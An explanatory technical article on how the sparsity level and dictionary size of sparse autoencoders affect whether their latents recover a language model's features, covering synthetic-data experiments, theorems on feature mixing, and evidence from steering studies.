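# Choosing the sparsity level and dictionary size of sparse autoencoders

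## What is being chosen, and how is it usually chosen?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rewrites each snapshot of the activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list it has learned. Whoever trains an SAE has to choose how many directions the list holds and how many of them may contribute to one snapshot. Both choices affect which directions the SAE finds, and researchers have mostly made them by default or by trial and error.

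### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of $d$ numbers, called the activation, for every token. In Pythia-70m, a small model often used in sparse autoencoder experiments, $d$ is 512. The individual coordinates, or neurons, are poor units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

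The usual remedy assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the $d$-dimensional space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the activation for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Properties that the model represents in this way are its features. The hypothesis is contested in some cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes representations of days and months that lie on a circle in a plane, though several ordinary features squeezed into one layer could also produce a circle.

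A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a model may represent many more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the network stores the difference $f_1 - f_2$. The difference is positive when only $f_1$ is present and negative when only $f_2$ is present. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the difference is then zero and both look absent. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 400. Superposition therefore causes few errors as long as few features are active at once, and an SAE relies on the same sparsity to separate the features.

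### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has one hidden layer, whose units are its latents. For an activation $x$ and a dictionary of $h$ latents, the encoder computes the latents' values $a$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the activation rule, which sets most of the $h$ values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

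$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p$$

The reconstruction error is the squared difference averaged over the data. The term $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalizes activity, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ revives dead latents, which have stopped firing. The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_p$ set how much each term counts. No term in the loss compares a latent with a feature of the model. Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds activations from few directions will consist of the model's own directions. Whether it does depends partly on the sparsity level and dictionary size.

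### Setting L0

L0 is the average number of latents active per input, and the activation rule determines how a researcher controls it. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. BatchTopK instead keeps the $b \times k$ largest values across a batch of $b$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. In BatchTopK, $k$ need not be a whole number; with 500 inputs and $k = 1.8$, the rule keeps 900 values. Neither rule needs the sparsity penalty $\mathcal{L}_s$.

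JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which the SAE learns during training. A value above the threshold passes unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. In the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, the sparsity penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,|a_i|\,\|w_i\|_2\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $c$ a constant. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, the sum roughly counts the active latents. A larger $\lambda_s$ generally gives a lower L0, but nobody can read the L0 off the weight in advance, so the researcher trains SAEs at several weights and measures the result. Older SAEs with a plain ReLU, which only zeroes negative values, work in a similar way: they penalize the sum of the latents' values, with the side effect of shrinking the values themselves.

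### Width, splitting and absorption

Width is the number of latents, $h$. Researchers set it well above $d$ because superposition allows for more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues stress that this width is not the number of features in the model, which is unknown. An SAE can also use fewer latents than it has. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that in tests on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, only 22% of the latents in a JumpReLU SAE of width 65,536 were alive at an L0 of 19, compared with 90% for a TopK SAE at about the same L0.

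Changing the dictionary size changes which concepts the latents represent, as well as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent that fires on the names of countries, while a larger one may instead have separate latents for European countries, African countries and so on. This is called feature splitting. Neither dictionary is clearly wrong, but they will lead an analyst to different conclusions about whether the model has a general feature for countries.

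Feature absorption is more harmful. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with C" and another for "Canada". Both should fire on the token "Canada", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the "Canada" latent's direction also includes "starts with C". The general latent then fires on "cat" and "copper" but not on "Canada", and anyone who uses it to detect an initial C will miss that word without warning. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the pressure for sparsity, because representing two properties with one combined latent takes less activity than using a separate latent for each. A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem called feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of features that have no latent of their own.

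### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody can look up the features of a real language model, so nobody can hold an SAE's dictionary against them. Researchers therefore generate artificial activations from features that they have chosen themselves. In their basic version Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pick a set of directions $f_i$ at right angles to one another, give each a probability of firing and a typical strength, and decide which features tend to occur together. Each artificial activation is the sum

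$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

where $m_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that input, or zero if the feature is absent. The average number of features present per input is the true L0, and only in data of this kind can anyone check it. With five features that each fire on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is 2. Their larger data set has fifty features in a hundred dimensions and a true L0 of 11.

Other designs force the directions to overlap. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) places 100 features in 50 dimensions, with five active per sample, and trains an SAE of 100 latents with $k = 5$. Because the experimenters know the true features, they can match the dictionary size and $k$ to them, then compare each latent's direction with the true one and its firing with the inputs on which the feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also construct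 the ideal SAE by hand, with the true directions as its decoder, so they can compare its reconstruction error with that of a trained SAE.

The weakness of the method is that its results are hard to apply to real models. A result on synthetic data holds for the generator that produced the data, and Shi and colleagues point out that applying it to a trained network requires knowing how the network's features are distributed, which no one knows. The generator is also built on the linear representation hypothesis, so these tests cannot provide evidence against it. Newer benchmarks are somewhat closer to real models. The survey describes one with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions that includes hierarchies, correlations and a few very common features among many rare ones.

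### What researchers do in practice

Many papers start from a default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a width of $4d$ and $k = 64$ unless otherwise stated. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* also defaults to $k = 64$ for TopK on real activations, with 8,192 latents. Other papers train at a few values. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits 8,192 latents to Pythia-70m, sixteen times the width of the layer, with $k$ at 64, 128 and 256. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparsity targets of 80 and 160 for all its models, which range from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. If larger models have more features active at once, the same two targets cannot suit every model.

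A more careful procedure is to train SAEs over a grid of settings and pick a combination with acceptable results. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) does this for networks that map a pixel's coordinates to its color. It tests four widths, from 1,024 to 8,192 latents, with five values of $k$, from 4 to 128. It scores the twenty combinations on two measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that ever fire, and the size of the image region each latent covers. The paper chooses 4,096 latents with $k = 32$, which did well on every score. Reconstruction had nearly stopped improving at 2,048 latents, and the paper gives the small regions as the deciding reason for its choice. But the regions kept shrinking up to 8,192 latents, so that score alone would have favored the largest dictionary. With the chosen settings, at least 85% of latents fired in the sweep, but 59 to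 74% were dead in the later layers of one type of network in the study.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, instead aim for an L0 of 50. They study policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their SAEs have four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and they keep the penalty weight, of those they tried, that gives the L0 closest to 50. They state this target as a rule without deriving it, and a target that works on one network evidently may not work on another. On the policy OpenVLA, the rule gave L0 values between 41 and about 50. On LingBot-VLA, they aimed for about 80 and chose the weight separately for each layer, because one weight gave very different sparsity at different layers. On a third policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, the weight that gave an L0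 closest to 50 produced SAEs that, at four of six sites in simulation, reconstructed activations worse than always predicting the mean. They dropped the rule for that policy, and their final SAEs at the middle layer had an L0 of 66 in one part of the network and 125 in another.

Published SAEs, which many researchers download instead of training their own, tend to have a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs and their latents, for which the training library SAELens also lists an L0. They found that most had an L0 below 100. They estimate that the right L0 for one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250.

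### The plot of L0 against reconstruction error

To compare kinds of SAE, researchers usually train each kind at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. The table gives points from such a plot that *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Activation rule and L0 | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, L0 of 20 | 3.11 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
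| TopK, L0 of 40 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 1.82 |
| JumpReLU, L0 of 19 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.69 |
| JumpReLU, L0 of 36 to 38 | 2.62 | 2.30 | 2.15 |

By convention, researchers compare SAEs at similar L0 and prefer the one with the lower error, which in this table is always TopK. For a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 20, doubling L0 lowers the error by 0.61, and quadrupling the width lowers it by 0.48. Because the error falls each time either setting grows, a researcher who wants a sparse code has to choose the settings for other reasons.

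Chanin and Garriga-Alonso identify and reject an assumption behind such plots, that L0 is a free choice and any value low enough to keep the code sparse is as valid as any other. Lowering L0 reduces accuracy somewhat, and their experiments indicate that it also damages the latents by making them mix features.

### Three meanings of a correct setting

To call a width or an L0 correct is to claim one of three things, and the claims need different evidence.

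A setting may be correct in the sense that it lets the SAE recover the model's features. Shi and colleagues' strict definition of identification requires the dictionary to contain the true directions, up to their order, sign and scale. This can be tested directly only on synthetic data, and even then the target must be chosen carefully. The survey reports an audit of SAE benchmarks in which, on the same synthetic data, the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the L0 at which the latents fired most accurately.

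A setting may instead be correct because it gives the shortest description, measured as the number of bits needed to transmit the activations using the dictionary at a fixed level of accuracy. Some of those bits identify the active latents. If all combinations are equally likely, specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 266 bits with a dictionary of 4,096 latents and about 394 with 65,536, so a wider dictionary must make up the difference through better reconstruction or fewer active latents. This standard can be applied to real activations because it doesn't require knowing the model's features, but it can conflict with recovery. When a "Canada" latent absorbs "starts with C", there is one fewer latent to transmit on that token, which may shorten the description while moving the dictionary further from the model's features.

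A setting may also be correct because it serves a task best, whatever the latents correspond to in the model. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to represent confounders, properties of a text that would otherwise distort an estimate of cause and effect. A selection step picks the latents that matter, and if it picks nearly all of them, the dictionary is probably too small. L0 was harder to choose. With 128 latents and $k$ at 8, 16, 32 and 64, sparser codes generally gave smaller errors in the estimated effect and let the analysis keep more of the data, whereas denser codes gave better coverage, which is how often the confidence interval contains the true effect. The paper recommends deciding which metric matters most and setting $k$ to suit it.

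## Why does a wrong L0 make latents mix features?

If L0 is lower than the number of features usually present, an SAE must leave some features out on some inputs. When a missing feature tends to occur together with the feature that a firing latent represents, adding a little of the missing feature to that latent's direction lowers the reconstruction error, so training produces a mixed latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate the effect on synthetic data and support it with two theorems. The theorems predict more mixing than the experiments show, probably because the theorems leave out the decoder bias.

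### Five features

The smallest experiment uses the five-feature data set, which has 20 dimensions and a true L0 of 2. Feature $f_0$ has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learns all five directions exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lower L0 to 1.8. They start this run at the correct dictionary to rule out the possibility that training just fails to find it. Training still moves the SAE away from that dictionary. The latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each take on a positive component of $f_0$, but not of one another. When the correlation with $f_0$ is -0.4 instead, the same four latents take on a negative component of $f_0$.

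Negative mixing may be the more troublesome kind in a language model, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". This latent would subtract some of the "Harry Potter" direction every time it fired, even on text unrelated to Harry Potter.

Further runs fix L0 at 1.8 and vary the correlation from -0.5 to 0.5. The average cosine similarity between $f_0$ and the other four latents rises with the correlation and is zero when the correlation is zero. When the correlation is fixed at 0.4 or -0.4, the mixing grows steadily as L0 falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, where L0 is more than 15% too low, the latents hardly resemble any feature, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could no longer measure the mixing systematically. However, each feature in this experiment is present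 on 40% of inputs, which is much denser than anyone expects in a language model.

Features at right angles are the easiest case for an SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also let the five feature directions overlap slightly, as superposition would cause them to. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE broke too badly to be informative. With an L0 of 1.9, they found the same pattern as before, with some added noise.

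### Fifty features

In the larger data set, the fifty features have random correlations. Their firing probabilities fall linearly from 34.5% for the first feature to 5% for the last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although these probabilities add up to about 9.9. They train SAEs at L0s of 5, 11 and 18.

| L0 | Resulting dictionary |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent is mixed, and those for the most frequent features are the worst |
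| 11 | Every latent matches a feature |
| 18 | Some latents are mixed, but many are correct |

At an L0 of 5, which is 6 too low, every latent mixes features, while at an L0 that is 7 too high, many latents do not. Longer training would not fix the dictionary learned at an L0 of 5, because that dictionary reconstructs the activations more accurately than the correct dictionary does at the same L0.

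### Changing L0 during training

An SAE that ends training at the correct L0 can still have a wrong dictionary if its L0 started too low. On data with a true L0 of 11, an SAE whose L0 moves from 20 to 11 during training recovers the correct features, but one whose L0 moves from 2 to 11 does not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that too low an L0 can leave an SAE permanently in a poor local minimum, where any small change to the weights increases the loss.

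A researcher who is unsure of the right L0 should therefore start too high and lower it gradually. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this in an experimental procedure that adjusts L0 during training and is designed to avoid going below the target, even briefly. Some ordinary training schedules also put the least pressure toward a low L0 at the start. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raise the weight of the sparsity penalty over the first 100 million tokens when they train JumpReLU SAEs on language models. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE with a constant $k$ has no such period, so a $k$ that is too low affects training from the first step.

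### Two features and one active latent

The first theorem concerns the smallest case in which an SAE has too few active latents. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal and, in the worked example, both have strength 1. The input contains $f_1$ alone with probability $P_1$, $f_2$ alone with probability $P_2$, and both with probability $P_{12}$. The SAE has two latents, but only one may fire on each input. It is tied (the encoder and decoder use the same directions) and has no biases. For an input $x$, the latent whose direction $w$ has the larger dot product $w \cdot x$ fires, and the SAE reconstructs the input as $(w \cdot x)\,w$.

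With the correct dictionary, $w_1 = f_1$ and $w_2 = f_2$, the SAE makes no error on inputs with one feature. On inputs with both it loses one of them, at a cost of 1, so the expected error is $P_{12}$. The proof keeps $w_2$ at $f_2$ and tilts the other latent:

$$w_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

Here $\alpha = 1$ is the correct direction, and a smaller $\alpha$ mixes in more of $f_2$. As long as $w_1$ is the latent that fires when both features are present, the expected error is

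$$E(\alpha) = \frac{P_1 (1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term is the error the tilt causes when $f_1$ occurs alone. The second is the error that remains when both features occur, and it is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$, where $w_1$ points halfway between the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$ and $P_2 = 0$, with neither feature present on the remaining 20% of inputs. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the error is about 0.308 on inputs with $f_1$ alone and 0.077 on inputs with both features, so mixing reduces the expected error by more than 60%, to about 0.154. The minimum expected error is about 0.153, at $\alpha \approx 0.62$.

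But this is not the best dictionary for the example. Since $f_2$ never occurs alone, a latent that points along $f_2$ never fires and is wasted. A better choice is to keep one latent at $f_1$ and point the other along the combination:

$$w_1 = f_1, \qquad w_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

When the input is $f_1$, the first latent has the larger value (1 against 0.71) and reconstructs the input exactly. When the input is $f_1 + f_2$, the second latent has the larger value (1.41 against 1) and also reconstructs the input exactly, so the expected error is zero. The proof doesn't cover this pair because it fixes $w_2$ at $f_2$.

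The best dictionary in this example still mixes features, so the theorem's conclusion still holds. But the mixing is feature absorption, because $f_2$ occurs only when $f_1$ does, as "Canada" occurs only with "starts with C". The example therefore does not isolate the gradual blending of correlated features in the five-feature runs, where each feature can occur without the others.

### The general theorem

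The second theorem covers any number of features at right angles, with one latent for each. The SAE is again tied and without biases, and it uses TopK. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ is not among the $k$ largest. Call this set of inputs $A$. Starting from the correct dictionary, tilt latent $i$ slightly toward the missing feature, so that its direction becomes $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, scaled back to length 1. The expected error $L$ then changes at the rate

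$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,]$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The reason is fairly simple. On the inputs in $A$, the SAE misses feature $j$ entirely, which costs $m_j^2$. After the tilt, latent $i$ supplies roughly $\varepsilon m_i$ of it, and the cost falls to about $(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2$, a saving of $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. The tilt also does harm on other inputs, but that harm grows with $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$ the saving is larger, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. This would explain why an SAE drifts away from the correct dictionary when it starts there.

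The theorem's condition concerns individual inputs, whereas the true L0 is an average over inputs. TopK allows the same number of latents on every input, so the condition holds whenever some input has more than $k$ features, even if $k$ equals the true L0. For example, with five independent features each present on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is 2, but 32% of inputs have three or more features. By the theorem's reasoning, training a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ on such data would favor mixing features. BatchTopK mostly avoids this problem because its number of active latents can vary between inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately and expect their BatchTopK results to apply to it, but the theorem gives a reason to doubt that they do.

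The theorem also gets the direction of mixing wrong. Strengths are positive, so $m_i m_j$ is positive on every input in $A$. The formula therefore always favors a positive $\varepsilon$, so every latent should take on positive components of every feature that ever goes missing while it fires. In the five-feature runs, however, $f_1$ to $f_4$ sometimes occur together, and their latents do not mix with one another. Mixing with $f_0$ disappears at zero correlation and turns negative for anti-correlated features. In a remark after the proof, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that correlation determines the sign of the expectation and that anti-correlated features make $-\varepsilon$ the direction of descent. This remark cannot be right, because the proof relies on $m_i m_j$ being positive.

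In the two-feature case, if the features are independent and each is present on 40% of inputs, each occurs alone on 24% and both occur on 16%. Without a bias, the best dictionary has one latent along $f_1$ and the other along roughly $0.89 f_2 + 0.45 f_1$, which halves the expected error from 0.16 with unmixed latents to 0.08. The theory therefore predicts heavy mixing at zero correlation, where the experiments found none.

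### What the decoder bias changes

The SAEs in the experiments do have a decoder bias, the constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. The following derivation, which is not from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds it back to the argument.

Start again from the correct directions, and let $b_j$ be the part of the bias that lies along feature $j$. When latent $j$ is active, it can allow for the bias and rebuild its feature exactly. When latent $j$ is silent, the error along $f_j$ is $m_j - b_j$, where $m_j$ is zero if the feature is absent. The value of $b_j$ that minimizes the squared error on those inputs is the average strength of the feature there:

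$$b_j = \mathbb{E}[\,m_j \mid \text{latent } j \text{ silent}\,]$$

The bias therefore already supplies the average amount of the missing feature, and latent $i$ can help only by predicting the deviations from that average. If latent $i$ tilts toward $f_j$ by a small $\varepsilon$, it adds $\varepsilon a_i$ along $f_j$, where $a_i$ is its value. To first order in $\varepsilon$, the expected error changes by

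$$-2\varepsilon\,P(j \text{ silent})\;\mathbb{E}[\,a_i (m_j - b_j) \mid j \text{ silent}\,] = -2\varepsilon\,P(j \text{ silent})\;\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, m_j \mid j \text{ silent})$$

The two sides are equal because $m_j - b_j$ averages zero on these inputs. When $b_j$ is zero, the left side reduces to the formula in the theorem.

The difference is the same as between a regression line through the origin and one with an intercept. The value of latent $i$ predicts the missing feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the slope. If the latent's value and the feature are never negative, a line through the origin can only slope upward. The bias adds an intercept, so the slope has the sign of the covariance.

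The table applies both formulas to features like those in the five-feature experiment. It assumes that each feature is present on 40% of inputs with strength 1, that latent $j$ misses 10% of its feature's occurrences regardless of which other features are present, and that latent $i$ misses none. The first row of results is the average of $a_i m_j$ over the inputs on which latent $j$ is inactive, and the second is the covariance of $a_i$ and $m_j$ over the same inputs.

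| Correlation of features $i$ and $j$ | -0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward $f_j$ without a bias | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Push toward $f_j$ with the best bias | -0.023 | 0 | 0.023 |
| Mixing in the experiments | negative | none | positive |

Only the version with a bias matches the experiments. It also explains why $f_1$ to $f_4$, which are uncorrelated, don't mix with one another. But it gives only the direction in which training moves a correct dictionary once the bias has settled, not how far the latents will move.

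An earlier experiment supports this account of the bias. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features of strength 1, with $f_1$ present on 25% of inputs and $f_2$ on 20%. In the derivation, having no latent for $f_2$ is equivalent to having one that never fires. When the features were independent, the latent learned only $f_1$, and the decoder bias contained $f_2$ with magnitude 0.2, the average strength of $f_2$, as the formula predicts.

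Chanin and colleagues then made the features depend on each other. When $f_2$ occurred only together with $f_1$, on a fifth of the inputs that contained $f_1$, the latent took on a positive component of $f_2$ about a quarter as large as its component of $f_1$. When $f_2$ was present on 10% of inputs with $f_1$ and 20% of inputs without it, the component was negative. When $f_2$ was present on 20% of inputs with $f_1$ and 10% of inputs without it, the component was positive, but only under a weak sparsity penalty. A strong penalty removed it, because a latent with a positive component of $f_2$ also fires on some inputs that contain $f_2$ alone, which adds to the penalty. Negative mixing does not make the latent fire more often, so a stronger penalty did not prevent it.

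The derivation also predicts a difference between activation rules that these experiments did not test. BatchTopK in effect applies one threshold to the whole batch, so a latent drops out when its own value is low, regardless of what else is in the input. Under TopK, a latent drops out because other latents on the same input have larger values. When feature $j$ is present but its latent has dropped out this way, other latents must be active, which creates a positive covariance even between independent features. TopK SAEs should therefore mix independent features to some extent, while BatchTopK SAEs should not. A more direct test would be to repeat the five-feature runs with the decoder bias held at zero; the mixing should then be positive at all three correlations.

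### Too high an L0

Much less is known about mixing when L0 is too high. The experiment with fifty features shows that it happens, and the run that lowered L0 from 20 to 11 indicates that it is reversible. Neither theorem applies here, because both depend on features being present while their latents are inactive, which doesn't have to happen when enough latents are active.

A small example, again not from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, suggests one possible cause. Suppose there are two features and both latents may fire on every input. Let the latents point along $f_1 - \varepsilon f_2$ and $f_2 - \varepsilon f_1$, for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. They can still rebuild $f_1$ exactly:

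$$f_1 = \frac{(f_1 - \varepsilon f_2) + \varepsilon\,(f_2 - \varepsilon f_1)}{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

The same holds for $f_2$ with the roles exchanged, and neither latent needs a negative value. The correct dictionary and all of these mixed ones have zero reconstruction error, so minimizing that error does not favor the correct one. At the true L0, the correct dictionary has a lower error, because the mixed ones need two active latents to reconstruct an input that contains one feature.

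On this account, latents can mix features when L0 is too high, but doing so does not lower the reconstruction error. That would fit the finding that many latents are correct at an L0 of 18, and that lowering L0 to the true value corrects the rest. This account does not explain which latents go wrong. It also assumes that the SAE can reach an error of zero. SAEs on language models never do, so additional active latents can always reduce the error further, and nobody has worked out what dictionary that favors.

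### Signs of mixing in language models

In language models, the evidence for mixing is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B onto every latent's direction and plot how often each value occurs. If latents are monosemantic, most of them should have a projection near zero on any input, because their feature is absent. If latents mix features, the projections should spread further from zero in both directions. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, the spread around zero is wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it is narrower still, but a second group of large projections appears. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and still too low for others.

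Chanin and colleagues also measured mixing by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. In BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer, with L0 between about 5 and 200, mixing was somewhat higher at very low L0, but the number of latents mattered much more. This measure detects only mixing with features that had no latent before. It could therefore miss most of the mixing that a low L0 causes, since mixing occurred in the five-feature runs even though every feature had a latent.

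### Consequences for steering

Steering means changing what a model writes by adding a direction to its activations during generation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that steering with a mixed latent would strengthen several features at once, in combinations the model never encounters, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Where the mixing is negative, steering also subtracts a feature's direction, and the opposite of that direction may not correspond to any concept. They suspect that this helps to explain why SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark. In AxBench, a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on its fluency, on whether it follows the instruction and on whether it includes the intended concept.

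Later results do not support this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with SAEs that have an L0 of only 10 or 11. They looked for latents whose firing matched users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the fifty best matches. For several of these sites, steering with the latents scored about as well as the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Versions of the SAEs with a higher L0 did about equally well. They also point out that the original AxBench results came from SAEs with a higher L0 than theirs, which makes a low L0 a less likely cause of the poor scores.

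*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares how well 13 published SAEs, from one layer but with different L0s, help a model resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) without making it less useful. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error was consistently related to how well the SAEs did this. The paper suggests that whether an SAE happens to contain useful directions for the task matters more, though it still predicts that heavily mixed latents would do harm.

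In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on three language models, at six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.54 at an L0 of 50, fell to 0.18 at 160 and 320, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. With only 15 SAEs at each level, the correlations at L0s above 50 could be due to chance. An L0 of 50 is far below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is right for one of these models. If mixing at that level made latents behave differently from their descriptions, one would expect the correlation to be weak there, but it was at its strongest. This does not show that SAEs with a low L0 steer better overall.

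The choice of latents may hide the effect of mixing in some of these studies. Wang and colleagues more than doubled their average steering scores on all three models by keeping only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma-2-2B, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested latents they had selected for a close match with a label. A dictionary in which most latents are mixed could still contain fifty that steer well, so a fair test of the prediction would compare latents drawn at random from SAEs that differ only in L0.

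## Can reconstruction and sparsity together identify the right dictionary?

Reconstruction and sparsity together cannot identify the right dictionary when L0 is below its true value. A dictionary that mixes features can then have a lower reconstruction error than the correct one at the same L0, so a researcher who compares the two by error and L0 will keep the wrong one. It is less clear whether the problem disappears when L0 and width are high enough.

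### The correct dictionary on the usual plot

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on their data set of fifty features, which they say has a true L0 of 11. They limited the ground-truth SAE, whose encoder and decoder both use the true directions, to an L0 of 5. Its reconstruction error on 100,000 samples was 4.88. The SAE they had trained at an L0 of 5, in which every latent mixes features, had a lower error of 2.73.

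The trained SAE also had lower error than the correct dictionary at the other L0s tested below the true one, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents hardly resemble the features. A training method that always found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of error against L0 than the method that produced this SAE.

The comparison slightly favors the trained SAE, which can use a decoder bias to reduce its error, while the ground-truth SAE has none. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the best bias would lower the ground-truth SAE's error by about 0.7, assuming that features have strength 1 and each is missed in the same fraction of its occurrences. About two-thirds of the gap would remain.

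### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add the amount of mixing as a third quantity beside L0 and error. They take their terms from information theory. A sender encodes an activation as latent values, and a receiver who already has the dictionary rebuilds the activation from them. The rate is the cost of the message, which they measure as the average number of active latents rather than in bits, so it is the same as L0. The distortion is the reconstruction error. For a dictionary of $m$ latents with directions $w_i$, and features with directions $f_\ell$, the polysemanticity is

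$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(w_i, f_\ell)\Big)$$

A latent that points along one feature contributes 0 to the sum. If the features are at right angles, a latent halfway between two of them contributes 1/2, and an equal mixture of four contributes 3/4. Computing $P$ requires the true features, which are known only for synthetic data. A dictionary can also score zero and still be wrong, for example if all its latents point along the same feature.

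Mencattini and colleagues then define $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ as the lowest rate of any SAE with distortion at most $D_0$ and polysemanticity at most $P_0$. They prove in their first theorem that this rate never rises when either limit is loosened. For example, if the distortion limit stays at 1 and the polysemanticity limit is raised from 0.1 to 0.3, every SAE that met the old limits still meets the new ones, so the lowest rate can only stay the same or fall. The same reasoning applies to the lowest distortion under limits on rate and polysemanticity.

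The theorem holds for any data and any class of SAEs, but its proof doesn't use the fact that $P$ measures mixing. It would also hold if $P$ measured the largest weight in the decoder. The theorem also allows ties, so requiring monosemantic latents may involve no tradeoff. The paper's summary that monosemanticity is "never a free lunch" therefore goes beyond the theorem, and the paper notes that there can be no tradeoff for some data.

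Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on twenty features in six dimensions, varying $k$ from 1 to 8 and the strength of a penalty on mixing. Less mixing came with a higher error or a higher $k$. But inputs contained only about 0.6 features on average, so even $k = 1$ was above the true L0. Twenty directions in six dimensions must also overlap heavily, which probably caused much of this trade-off.

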